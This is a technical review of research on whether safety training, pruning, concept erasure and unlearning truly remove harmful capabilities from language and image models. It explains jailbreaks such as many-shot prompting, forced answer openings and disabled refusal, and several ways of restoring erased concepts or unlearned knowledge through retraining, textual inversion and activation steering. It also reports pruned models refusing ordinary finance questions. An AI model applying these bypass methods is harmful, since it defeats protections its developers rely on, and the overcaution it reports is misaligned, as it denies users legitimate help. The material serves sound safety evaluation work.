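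Prompt-based attacks mostly did worse against the pruned models. Translating the requests and adding a role-play instruction produced average scores of 0.15 to 0.34 before pruning, and pruning reduced these by more than 99%. The exception was many-shot prompting, which fills the prompt with invented exchanges where the assistant complies. The pruned Llama scored at most 0.004 with up to four such exchanges, but 0.245 with 16, slightly above the unpruned model's 0.218. Examples in the prompt can apparently make up for some of the missing weights. The pruned Qwen models stayed below 0.05 however many examples the prompt contained.

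The effect depended on which weights were deleted. Deleting the same number of random weights, matched by size and location in the network, changed neither harmfulness nor general ability. Deleting the next-ranked weights on the harmful list had a smaller effect.

Deleting the weights for one kind of harm also reduced other kinds. Orgad and colleagues chose weights using a single category, such as malware, excluding any request that also belonged to the category they would test. Deleting those weights substantially reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content, even when refusal was disabled and the opening of the response was forced. The weights for different harms overlapped considerably with each other but had almost no overlap with the weights for trivia questions.

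Writing malware requires quite different knowledge from writing hate speech, so a cut that impairs both has probably damaged something that harmful answers share and left most of the knowledge specific to each intact.

### Refusing and generating

Orgad and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, deleting weights that make the models refuse harmful requests. The table shows harmfulness scores and refusal rates for two of the models. To measure harmfulness, the researchers forced the opening words of each answer, except after deleting the refusal weights, when this wasn't necessary.

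| Model and cut | Harmfulness | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 0.55 | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, generation | 0.04 | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusal | 0.73 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, none | 0.17 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, generation | 0.00 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, refusal | 0.78 | 4% |

They describe this as a double dissociation, since damage to either ability leaves the other working. I don't think the table alone supports that, because refusing and complying are two outcomes of one choice. If the model had a single dial for willingness to help with harm, turning it down would give more refusals and fewer harmful answers, and turning it up would do the opposite. The weights for this refusal cut even come from the opposite end of the same ranking. (A different refusal cut, with almost no weights in common, gave similar results.)

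The scores with refusal disabled and the opening of the answer forced are better evidence for two mechanisms. If the models had only a mechanism controlling willingness to answer, the pruned ones should have gone back to writing good harmful answers under those conditions. They did not, though the 32-billion-parameter Qwen came fairly close.

The two sets of weights are also in different places. Orgad and colleagues repeated each cut within a limited range of layers to find the narrowest range that kept the effect. For refusal, five to seven neighboring layers were enough in all three models, which have 32, 48 and 64 layers. For harmful generation, Llama needed 16 of its 32 layers, and in the Qwen models no half of the network reproduced the full effect. This fits their description of refusal as a narrow gate in front of abilities that remain intact.

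But the pruned models' outputs suggest that they may still have been partly refusing. With refusal disabled and the opening of its answer forced, Llama produced fragments such as "not safe, legal, and healthy topic", which read like the remains of a refusal. Some of its lower score may therefore come from refusal mechanisms that the intervention missed. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen sometimes repeated a single letter, a clearer sign that its ability to carry out the request was damaged. The damage was specific to harmful requests, since both models' answers to trivia questions stayed about as coherent as before.

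The pruned models could still reason about harm. Because of the gate, they refused nearly every request to explain why something was harmful, but after a forced opening they gave explanations that another model rated 4.2 out of 5 for Llama and 3.9 for Qwen, down from 4.6 and 5.0 before pruning. Llama also became overcautious, labeling 32% of harmless requests as harmful, compared with 2% before.

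Cutting refusal, by contrast, could damage the model's explanations. After the broader of the two refusal cuts, Qwen said that a request to pirate software was harmful because the phrase "pirate software" is ambiguous.

### Recovery after thirty examples

Orgad and colleagues then fine-tuned the pruned models on 30 harmful requests with harmful answers, which restored most of the models' harmfulness score. Thirty examples are far too few to teach a model about malware, weapons and fraud, so most of the knowledge must have survived the pruning.

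A judge model still rated the pruned models' recovered answers as less useful to a malicious user than answers from unpruned models with the same fine-tuning, which had a median rating of 9 out of 10. When asked for a tool that generates fake reviews, the unpruned Llama wrote a specification with several features, while the pruned one wrote only a name and a one-sentence description. StrongREJECT scored these answers 0.95 and 0.81, so it probably overstates how much of the behavior the pruned models recovered.

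By the definitions used here, pruning removes the behavior only partially, and a little retraining can largely restore it. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions reversed less of the removal. It raised the harmfulness score of the unpruned Llama to 0.300 and that of the pruned Llama to only 0.036. The scores for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen were much closer, at 0.224 unpruned and 0.153 pruned.

### Alignment training makes the parts separable

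Results from models at different stages of training don't fit the simplest two-factor explanation, in which pretraining builds the skill and safety training adds a gate without changing anything behind it.

The developers of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, released checkpoints from each stage of training. For each checkpoint, Orgad and colleagues measured the largest reduction in harmfulness they could get while losing no more than ten percentage points of trivia accuracy. They disabled refusal only in the checkpoints that had instruction training.

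| Stage of training | Reduction with forced opening | Reduction with refusal also disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 47% | Not tested |
| Further pretraining | 55% | Not tested |
| Long-context training | 78% | Not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 39% |
| Preference optimization (DPO) | 98% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% |

After supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, the cut worked mainly by making the model refuse more. The refusal rate under forced openings rose from 46% to 96%, and over half of the benefit disappeared when refusal was disabled. The cut strongly impaired generation itself only from preference optimization onward.

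Yet preference optimization had not made the unpruned model any worse at producing harmful answers. With refusal disabled and the opening forced, the last three checkpoints scored 0.60, 0.64 and 0.62. Answers after entry were about as harmful as before, but they now depended on a small set of weights that a researcher could delete with little loss. Sampling answers alone would not reveal this change.

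It also fits the derivation for preference pairs, in which complete unwanted answers give the execution mechanism its own gradient. The toxicity result for GPT2-medium doesn't contradict it, because the unwanted skill survived DPO there too, and Lee and colleagues didn't test whether the skill had become easier to cut out.

Other models show a similar pattern. With forced openings and the same limit on lost accuracy, the cut reduced harmfulness by 57% in the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B and by 95% in the instruction-tuned version. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had instruction training but no explicit safety training, the reduction was only 40% with refusal disabled. The pretrained Qwen models were already highly separable, but they also refused fairly often, so their pretraining data may have contained examples of refusals.

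Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a controlled experiment. Later checkpoints have had more training of every kind, so something other than DPO may have caused the jump in OLMo-3. Size also mattered among the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models. The researchers could not separate harmful generation from general ability at 1.5 billion parameters, and the separation was clearest at 14 and 32 billion.

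*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) gives independent evidence that tuning reorganizes a model's internals, in this case how the model sorts incoming prompts. The method groups similar activations into regions. In the pretrained Gemma-2-2B, at most 23% of harmful prompts fell into regions that contained no benign prompts. In the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, the share was between 23% and 53% in the middle layers. After instruction tuning, the shares reached 99% and 100% in the best layers. Moving activations from the harmful regions toward the benign ones made the tuned models give substantive answers to 28 and 29 of 32 harmful requests. The pretrained models therefore separated harmful prompts from benign ones only partly, and tuning added the rest of the separation that the gate relies on.

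### What the cut could not separate

Orgad and colleagues tested whether the method could remove any given ability by applying it to factual knowledge, using the models' answers to trivia questions. It could not remove this knowledge without also reducing harmful generation, which fell roughly in proportion to factual accuracy.

That is a warning for unlearning, where the target is often a set of facts. It is weaker evidence about how knowledge is organized, because harmful answers also need facts, so damage to factual recall should make instructions for a crime less accurate even if the two abilities use separate weights. A comparison with an ability that needs few facts would be better evidence.

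The cut for harmful generation also had side effects. It lowered scores on instruction following more than on other general tests, and it affected harmless topics close to forbidden ones. On ordinary questions about personal finance, the pruned Llama refused 70% of the time, up from 2%. The Qwen models mostly still answered, but the 14-billion-parameter one apologized first in 73% of cases. Some of the deleted weights evidently help the model accept legitimate requests, so the cut affected whether the model answers as well as its ability to generate harmful content.

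Orgad and colleagues claim only that the deleted weights are necessary for harmful answers. If they keep those weights and delete all the others, the model collapses, because a harmful answer also needs grammar, general knowledge and the ability to follow a request. The execution mechanism is therefore much larger than the part they found, which harmful answers need but most other answers don't.

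The same method gives some of the missing evidence on emergent misalignment. Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. They identified the weights that supported these answers, deleted them from the original model and repeated the fine-tuning. The pruned models learned to give the bad advice about as well as the unpruned ones had, but they gave fewer misaligned answers on other subjects. Deleting the weights for harmful generation did not reliably have this effect, so complying with harmful requests and spreading misalignment from one topic to others seem to depend on different weights. These tests didn't force the openings of the answers either, so they still don't separate entry from execution.

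### Early and late layers together

Describing post-training as a gate or a wrapper suggests that it adds a separate piece to the original network. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, tested this by building hybrids of a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version. Each hybrid takes its early layers from one model and its late layers from the other, usually switching about 60% of the way through.

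Zhou compared five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and found that most of the tuned late layers' effect depended on early layers that had changed along with them. Both models in a pair ran on the same text up to the first point where they preferred different next tokens. Zhou then measured how far swapping in the tuned late layers shifted the output toward the tuned model's choice. The shift was 0.76 logits when the early layers came from the base model and 2.44 when they came from the tuned one. Logits measure log-odds, so the odds of the tuned model's token against the base model's rose by a factor of about 2 in the first case and 11 in the second.

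This isn't true of all fine-tuning. The late layers of OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics, work about as well after the base model's early layers as after OpenMath2's own, much as a wrapper would. On mathematical prompts, they added 3.43 logits after the base model's early layers and 3.28 after OpenMath2's.

The way a behavior is triggered can affect how much a model's late layers depend on its early ones. In a controlled experiment, Zhou fine-tuned models to give answers as plain text, JSON, XML or reversed text. The prompt requested the format either in ordinary words or with a meaningless code such as "DAX". The target answers were identical, and the models learned both versions almost perfectly. But with the codes, the late layers depended more on the tuned early layers, by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B. This dependence increased in all six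 pairs of training runs.

One explanation is that the base model already recognizes an ordinary request for JSON, while the tuned model has to learn what a new code means before its late layers can act on it. If so, changing only the trigger can change the computation that produces the behavior, even when the output stays the same. An edit that works for one trigger might then fail for another.

Zhou's measurements are of single tokens in hybrid networks that nobody would deploy, and they don't identify particular circuits. Only a quarter of the prompts in the comparison of five pairs were about safety, so the results are better evidence about instruction tuning in general than about refusal.

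## Concepts erased from image generators

Zhou's hybrids split a network by layer. With image generators, researchers can also split the work by time, using one model to start a picture and another to finish it. This is the closest image equivalent to forcing the opening of a text answer, and it has recovered erased concepts that a search for better prompts did not.

### How text steers a picture

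A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture over a series of steps, often about 50. At each step it estimates which part of the current picture is noise and removes some of it. The prompt influences every step through cross-attention layers, where each region of the picture takes in information from the words.

The direction of a step depends on the slope of log P(x | c), where x is the noisy picture and c is the prompt. Bayes' rule splits this slope in two:

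slope of log P(x | c) = slope of log P(x) + slope of log P(c | x)

The first part points toward plausible pictures of any kind, and the second toward pictures that fit the prompt. Developers usually multiply the second part by a constant above one to make pictures follow the prompt more closely. The tutorial site AI Summer notes that a developer can adjust the two parts separately. A concept could therefore vanish from a model's pictures because the prompt no longer leads to it, or because pictures of it are no longer plausible under the model.

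In an early study, *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018) showed that researchers can change internal parts of a trained image generator separately. They studied older kinds of generator, which turn a list of random numbers into a picture in a single pass. While the network produced one picture, they replaced the activity of some channels in a middle layer with those channels' activity from another picture. When they chose the groups of channels well, the resulting picture combined features of both and could show an object against a background it had not appeared with before.

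Under their strict definition, a group of channels is modular if every state it can take is compatible with every state the other channels can take. But even if a part can be swapped by hand, training may also change other parts.

### Avoidance and destruction

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways to erase a concept. Guidance-based avoidance steers the model away from the concept, but the model may still be able to generate it. Destruction-based removal makes images of the concept unlikely whatever the prompt, so a model still guided toward the concept generates something similar instead.

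They tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model that is now old but still common in this research:

- UCE calculates new cross-attention weights directly, so that the concept's name leads to something else.
- RECE makes similar edits repeatedly, each time finding and erasing inputs that still produce the concept.
- ESD-x fine-tunes the cross-attention layers to steer away from the concept.
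- ESD-u has the same aim but changes the rest of the denoising network.
- Task Vector fine-tunes a copy to produce the concept more often, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction.
- Gradient ascent trains on 500 pictures of the concept with the usual loss reversed.
- STEREO searches for prompts that bring the concept back and fine-tunes the model against them.

The 13 concepts were ten objects, including churches, parachutes and golf balls, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. The table shows how often a classifier recognized the erased concept under four conditions. The last column gives the same measure for concepts that nobody had tried to erase.

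| Method | Ordinary prompt | Learned word | Continued after 5 steps | Continued after 10 steps | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
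| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

With ordinary prompts, both UCE and gradient ascent appear to remove the concept. Textual inversion uses 100 pictures of the concept to search for a new input vector that makes the model draw it, without changing any weights. With this vector, the concept reappeared in 71.2% of UCE's pictures but only 0.6% of gradient ascent's. A single word vector can hold little information about what a parachute looks like, so UCE's weights must still have supplied most of the picture.

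Gradient ascent resisted some searches for the erased concept better than others. UnlearnDiffAtk, which looks for adversarial prompts, recovered the concept in 6.5% of images from the model erased by gradient ascent, compared with 26.8% for UCE.

The difference between gradient ascent and UCE fits the earlier derivations. Developers train a diffusion model by adding a random amount of noise to a finished picture and having the model predict that noise. Gradient ascent reverses this training on pictures of the concept, so it affects every stage of generation, however rarely the model would start such a picture on its own, whereas UCE changes only how the prompt's words affect the picture. Training on complete unwanted answers in DPO has an effect similar to that of gradient ascent.

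### Finishing another model's picture

For the two middle columns, Lu and colleagues ran the original model for 5 or 10 of its 50 steps, then passed the unfinished picture to the edited model. As with a prefill, the score depends on whether the edited model continues drawing the concept and is able to finish it. The classifier recognized the concept in 78.0% of the pictures that the original model finished itself.

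STEREO resisted textual inversion, scoring 6.3%, but scored 21.2% when it continued an unfinished picture from the tenth step. Its training had blocked many text inputs that led to the concept, but an unfinished picture is a different kind of input. The first ten steps supply some of the church or parachute, but they can't account for the whole result, since gradient ascent got the same start and reached only 3.2%.

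STEREO's scores also suggest that an image's subject is mostly set early in generation, much as refusal training acts mainly on the first few tokens. If the model were equally likely to leave the concept at every step, starting at step 5 instead of step 10 would lower the score from 21.2% to about 18%. The score actually fell to 3.2%, so the model must be more likely to leave the concept in steps 6 to 10 than in later steps.

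Two further tests give weaker evidence. In one, the experimenters blanked out a square in the middle of a picture and had each model fill it in. The classifier recognized the concept in 77.7% of the pictures from the original model and 61.7% of those from the model erased with gradient ascent. But it scored the whole picture, including the untouched surroundings, so it could recognize the concept even if the model hadn't drawn it.

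The other test added extra noise after each step, which lets a picture differ more from what the model would usually produce. The concept came back in 21.9% of UCE's pictures and 27.7% of ESD-u's, counting the best of 24 tries per prompt as judged by a separate image-matching model. A standard sampler with ordinary randomness had already produced 16.9% for UCE and 13.0% for ESD-u, so the extra noise itself may have contributed little for UCE. As with Llama 2, changing the sampling settings was enough to get past some of the protection.

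The published version of the paper adds a test in which a classifier steers the unfinished picture toward the erased concept. Lu and colleagues report that this revealed traces of the concept even in models that had resisted other tests. They conclude that most existing methods make the model avoid a concept rather than destroy the concept within it.

### Guidance and entry

UCE, ESD-x and RECE mainly make the concept's name less likely to produce the concept, so they come closest to changing the entry probability, the chance that the model starts generating the concept. Gradient ascent and Task Vector also damage execution, the model's ability to finish generating the concept once it has been started. STEREO lowers the entry probability for many routes to the concept but leaves the model some ability to finish a picture that another model has started.

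Guidance affects more than entry, however, because it acts on the picture at all 50 steps. Weakening or reversing it makes the model less likely to begin a concept and also more likely to abandon one. Abandoning a concept is easier for a diffusion model than for a language model, because a diffusion model can change any part of an unfinished picture until the last step, while a language model cannot change the tokens in a prefill.

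Avoidance is also quite different from refusal. Kwon's language models still recognized requests as harmful when they refused them. An edit to cross-attention may instead make the generator misinterpret the word "church" and draw something else. Textual inversion gets around this by giving the concept a new name, which is a different kind of attack from using prompts to overcome a refusal.

Lu and colleagues' definition of destruction doesn't exactly match removal either. It depends on how likely the model is to generate pictures of the concept without a prompt, and low entry alone could make that likelihood small.

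Which weights an edit changes also matters. ESD-x and ESD-u have the same aim, but ESD-x changes only the cross-attention weights, and prompting with a learned word brought the concept back about twice as often after ESD-x as after ESD-u.

### Damage to other concepts

In these experiments, the methods that erased a concept most thoroughly scored lower on unrelated concepts. For each of the four methods that scored above 70% on unrelated concepts, a learned word brought the erased concept back at least 31.8% of the time. The three methods that held this rate to 6.3% or less scored between 52.2% and 60.4% on unrelated concepts.

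Some of the apparent thoroughness could therefore be general damage, since a model that often fails to draw anything recognizable will also often fail to draw the erased concept. But after gradient ascent, the model still drew unrelated concepts recognizably about half the time, so general damage alone cannot explain a score of 0.6%.

Related concepts are probably hard to separate because they look so similar. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model gets worse at drawing people in general as developers erase more celebrities from it. Each erasure suppresses some features that all faces need. The paper's method groups the celebrities and restricts the weight changes to directions that should not affect the category "person".

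Other recent papers also report less damage to unrelated concepts. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) describes erasing 100 celebrities in 4.3 seconds with little effect on others. Its tests on objects used prompts such as "a photo of the" followed by the class name, which hardly distinguish UCE from gradient ascent. The method in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) preserved other cartoon characters better than an earlier method, but erased Mickey Mouse less completely when it had to erase other characters too. An edit can more easily score well on unrelated concepts if it only has to suppress the target concept.

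### Newer audits

Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, measures how hard one has to push an edited model, step by step, before it draws the concept. In theory, the smallest sufficient push equals −log P(concept), the negative log-probability that the model would draw the concept unaided. The table compares this barrier for nudity with how often it appeared in 1,500 ordinary samples from explicit prompts:

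| Method | Barrier | Pictures with nudity |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion | near 0 | 85.5% |
| UCE | 3.9 | 16.4% |
| ESD-x | 75.5 | 9.8% |
| RECE | 224.5 | 1.4% |

Safe Latent Diffusion steers the model away from unsafe content as it runs, without changing its weights. It let unsafe content through on only 14.1% of the less explicit prompts in a standard benchmark, but on 88.2% of the explicit ones, barely better than the unedited model.

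The barriers rank methods well. In all 18 comparisons between two methods for the same concept, the one with the higher barrier let the concept through less often. But the barriers can't be read as log-probabilities. Where the concept got through 9.8% of the time, the barrier was 75.5 nats, while that rate corresponds to 2.3 nats. Zhu relies only on the rankings.

Zhu's audit places ESD-x among the deeper methods, whereas Lu and colleagues treat it as avoidance. Zhu's test keeps the concept's name in the prompt while pushing the model toward the concept, so the barrier is high if the edit has made that name steer generation elsewhere. Textual inversion replaces the name. Zhu also found that text attacks could still break some models with high barriers, as we would expect if a low entry probability can raise the barrier while the skill survives.

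In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to restore erased concepts by editing activations. They compared the original model's activations on prompts that differed only in the concept, such as a cat and a dog in the same scene. From the features that had weakened after erasure, they built a fixed direction and added it to the erased model's activations at every step. They tested six erasure methods, including the newer SPEED, MACE and SDErasure. The concept came back in 26 of 28 combinations of method and concept for objects and nudity, but in only 14 of 39 for styles and copyrighted characters or logos. Both exceptions among the objects involved ESD-u, the only one of the six methods that changes weights outside cross-attention.

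Those counts are probably too high. The researchers counted the better result from two ways of choosing where to intervene, and they had already used the test scenes while developing the method. For cats erased with UCE, the success rate was 76% in the original test but only about 15% (7 of 48 pictures) in a fresh test with fixed settings, against none with a random direction. The failures are not conclusive either, since a simpler direction brought back the brushwork of Van Gogh and Monet where the main method had mostly failed.

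The direction itself carries information from the original model, as in the restoration test on image classifiers. The direction could produce the concept even when the prompt didn't mention that concept, and it sometimes produced cat fur without a cat.

Searching for the right starting noise can make a model draw an erased concept. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, 2025) found many such starting points for every picture tested. In *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, 2026), starting noise worked out from existing pictures brought most erased classes back in over half of cases, even with an empty prompt. But *TINA+* (2026) reports that an unconstrained search can produce recognizable pictures of the target even from a network with random weights. Such a network has never learned to draw anything, so the search itself must have put the picture into the noise. *TINA+* therefore restricts the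 search to noise levels that a real diffusion process would produce.

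## Retraining an edited model

Like an unrestricted search for starting noise, retraining can recover what an edit left in the model, but it can also supply the missing content itself. Distinguishing recovery from new learning requires a control, and the right control depends on whether the edit targeted facts or a skill.

### Three ways to unlearn

Unlearning methods for language models usually need two sets of text. The forget set contains what the model should lose, and the retain set contains other text on which its behavior should stay the same.

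Gradient ascent trains the model to lower log P(y | x) on the forget set, where ordinary training would raise it. Many versions add ordinary training on the retain set, a combination known as gradient difference. The log-probability of a whole text contains an entry term and an execution term, and the method pushes both down. But a log-probability has no lower bound, so the method has no natural stopping point. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B, using the biology and computer security parts of WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Gradient ascent raised the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, about a thousandfold even on Wikipedia articles. Shankar and colleagues add that ascent takes a new path instead of retracing the original training backwards,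 and that this path leaves much of the internal representation intact.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) keeps only the unwanted half of DPO's preference pairs. For a text x in the forget set, its loss is

−(2/β) × log σ(−β × log(π(x)/π₀(x)))

where π is the current model, π₀ the original one and σ the logistic function. Differentiating shows that training lowers log π(x) with a weight of 2σ(β × log(π(x)/π₀(x))). The weight starts at 1, where NPO matches gradient ascent, and shrinks as the text becomes less likely. With β at 0.1, it is 0.24 after a drop of 20 nats and 0.013 after a drop of 50. This limits the damage, but the weight depends on the probability of the whole text. If the first few tokens alone account for a drop of 50 nats, the pressure on all the later tokens nearly stops too. NPO can therefore end up changing mostly entry, although its loss covers the full text.

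Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes a model's activations instead of directly training its output probabilities. At a chosen layer, it trains the model to minimize ‖h − c × u‖² for every token of the forget set, where h is the activation, u is a fixed random direction and c is a chosen length. A second term keeps activations on the retain set close to their original values. The later layers then receive noise when the text is about the forbidden subject. This is meant to disrupt the model's ability to produce the behavior, so it should fail even when the start of an answer is supplied. But the loss does not require the model to erase the stored knowledge. The model could learn to detect the subject and overwrite its activations, in which case undoing the overwriting would make the knowledge usable again.

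### What fast recovery can mean

If an edit lowered only the entry probability, retraining has few parameters to re-estimate, and the behavior should return after a handful of examples. A quick return is weaker evidence that the edit lowered only entry. In the rhyming model, restoring entry from 0.03 to 0.30 requires a rise of 2.6 in log-odds, and restoring success from 0.08 to 0.80 requires 3.8. If a single number controlled each factor, both edits would be about equally easy to undo. Retraining takes long only when the edit has destroyed something that many numbers have to specify, such as which words sound alike. A relearning test therefore measures how much the model has to relearn, which doesn't always show which factor the edit changed. For example, pruning damaged execution in Orgad and colleagues' models but left most of its content intact, and the models recovered after thirty examples.

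Fast recovery can also occur when none of the removed knowledge survived. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, showed this with TOFU, a benchmark of facts about 200 invented authors. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly even though it could not have known anything about these authors, presumably because the questions share patterns that make some wrong options easy to spot. An unlearned model that improved by the same amount would appear to have remembered the facts.

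Feng and colleagues raise the same suspicion about optimized prompts. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits, and they calculate that encoding the correct answers in one well-known attack on WMDP would take about 1,430. But the attackers had optimized their string on fewer than ten questions, so it can't have contained the answers to more than a thousand others. The string may have given the model some information about the format, but most of the biology must have already been in the model.

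The size of the retraining set matters for the same reason. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment in which RMU lowered a model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions to 29.9%. Retraining on five samples from the retain set raised it to 62.4%, close to the original 64.4%, even though five samples are too few to teach that much biology.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test in which the retraining data cannot reveal the answers. They chose facts that cannot be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They applied unlearning to all of these facts and split them at random into two sets, T and V. The attacker retrains the model on T, and the model is then scored only on V.

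One standard for removing a fact from a model is that the edited weights should contain no information about it. For example, if a model has unlearned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, its weights should not differ in any predictable way from what they would have been if the founding year had been 1949.

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts in T and 157 in V. Deeb and Roger tried gradient difference, RMU and training on incorrect answers. They used plain text to make the model unlearn the facts, then used multiple-choice questions to retrain it on T and test it on V. The recovery rate was the edited model's accuracy on V after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For knowledge from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for every method when unlearning had reduced accuracy on retained material by no more than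 5%.

Guessing inflates the recovery rate. With four options, a model without the relevant knowledge still gets about 25% right. If the original model scores 70%, complete removal would give a recovery rate of 36%, and a rate of 88% means that about 81% of the accuracy above chance came back. Even with this correction, most of the knowledge was still in the model.

As a control, Deeb and Roger used randomly generated names and birth years. A model that had never seen any of them reached at most 31.2% on V after retraining on T, a little above chance, so it learned almost nothing about V from T. They also taught a model these birthdays by fine-tuning and then unlearned them. RMU again left most of the facts recoverable, but with the other two methods the recovery rate stayed below 35%, about what guessing would produce if the original model knew nearly all the answers. Facts from recent fine-tuning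 seem easier to remove than facts from pretraining. Models also learn TOFU's facts by fine-tuning, so results on it may overstate how well a method works.

A low score on V does not prove that an edit removed the facts. If the edit hid each fact in a different way, retraining on T would not recover V. Deeb and Roger tried to build a difficult case by teaching birthdays to the first half of the layers and unlearning some of them with the second half, while requiring the model to keep others from the same list. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

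The design works only for facts that are independent of each other, so it doesn't work for an ability like writing code, which nobody can divide into two unrelated halves.

### Recovery from harmless data

*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) set a looser rule, requiring only that the retraining data not directly reveal the answers to the test questions. In one experiment, a model that had unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel reproduced it after training on general descriptions of the characters. Researchers call this benign relearning, and many have attributed it to the topic shared by the retraining data and the unlearned text.

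*Rethinking Benign Relearning* disputes that explanation. BLUR, an earlier benchmark, compared models after one pass of retraining on text of high, medium or low relevance to the forgotten topic. The training sets differed in size, so some models received more updates than others. The later paper's experiments gave every model the same number of updates and recorded its best score at any step, and most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as relevant text.

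In a test on TOFU, the form of the retraining questions mattered more than whether they contained the forgotten names. The experimenters tested whether retraining would make a model again give the full names of authors it had unlearned. One retraining set asked other questions about the same authors and included their names (one question asks where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born). The other asked for the full names of different authors and included none of the forgotten names. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, only the second set brought the forgotten names back, and it did so within a few updates.

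The recovery of the names after retraining is good evidence that the edit had changed whether the model begins a sentence that gives an author's name. The retraining data didn't contain the names, so it could not have taught them. But it did train the model to begin such sentences, and the forced opening described earlier had already shown that the model then completes them with the right name. Paraphrasing the forget set in many ways before unlearning made the names harder to recover, presumably because the model could no longer satisfy the loss by avoiding one sentence pattern.

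### When the control relearns too

For image classifiers, researchers can often train a control network from scratch without the forgotten class. This control may relearn the class almost at once. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) tested networks that recognize handwritten digits, with 3 as the digit to forget. After only the last layer was refitted on all ten digits, the original networks recognized 97.5% of the 3s, the edited ones 96.8% to 98.5%, and those first trained without any 3s 95.3%. Training on the other nine digits had apparently given this last group most of the features needed to recognize a 3.

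A fairer score places the edited model between the control and the original, all after the same retraining:

relative recovery = (edited − control) / (original − control)

Relative recovery is 0 if the edited model relearns like a control that never had the skill and 1 if it relearns like the original. In the digit test, refitting the last layer is almost useless for judging an edit, because only 2.2 percentage points separate the original from the control. A second test in the same work separates them better by fitting one linear map from a network's last internal features to those of the original network. It gives 97.1% for the original, 58.6% for the control and 84.1% for networks edited by plain fine-tuning, so the edited networks have a relative recovery of 0.66.

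The control's score in that test ranged from 47% to 71% across five training runs, so one retrained network is not enough as a control. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) uses the whole distribution of retrained models as its reference. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports the relearning scores of edited classifiers relative to a retrained network.

The steering results of Jang and colleagues also need to be compared with a retrained control. Their control had seen birds in general pretraining, so steering restored nearly all its accuracy on them. With steering, a model edited by fine-tuning reached only 46% and 51% at two of the three layers tested. It reached 94% at the third, which would suggest that the edit had failed if the control had not scored 99.4%.

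Jang and colleagues conclude that retraining from a pretrained checkpoint merely suppresses the class. That is fair if the goal was a model that cannot recognize birds. But retraining did remove the influence of the bird pictures in the later dataset, whatever the steering score, because the retrained model was never trained on them.

### When nothing comes back

A flat recovery curve can be just as misleading. Ataee and Triantafillou retrained 11 of their edited Llama models with a fixed budget and compared the accuracy regained on hazardous questions with how much each edit had changed the model internally:

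| Internal change | Methods | Accuracy regained, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 3 | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Large on hazardous topics, small on general text | 5, including RMU and NPO | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Large on general text too | 3, including gradient ascent | 0 to 1.2 |

If the methods were ranked only by how little knowledge returned after retraining, the top six would be three that had never removed the knowledge and three that had ruined the model.

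In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight unlearning methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B Instruct, then tried 11 attacks, six of which changed activations or weights. After the best of those six, accuracy on hazardous biology questions returned to between 57% and 71% for seven of the methods, compared with 70% for the original model. The eighth method, Tamper Attack Resistance, held accuracy to 36%. But that model scored 0.12 on a benchmark of long written answers, compared with 0.78 for the original, and its writing was often not fluent.

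The retraining attack may also be too weak to recover what was removed. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), retraining with stochastic gradient descent, the simplest optimizer, recovered nothing from any model, and retraining with Adafactor destroyed every model's general usefulness. The more common optimizer AdamW recovered forgotten text, most of all when the retraining data mixed the forget and retain sets.

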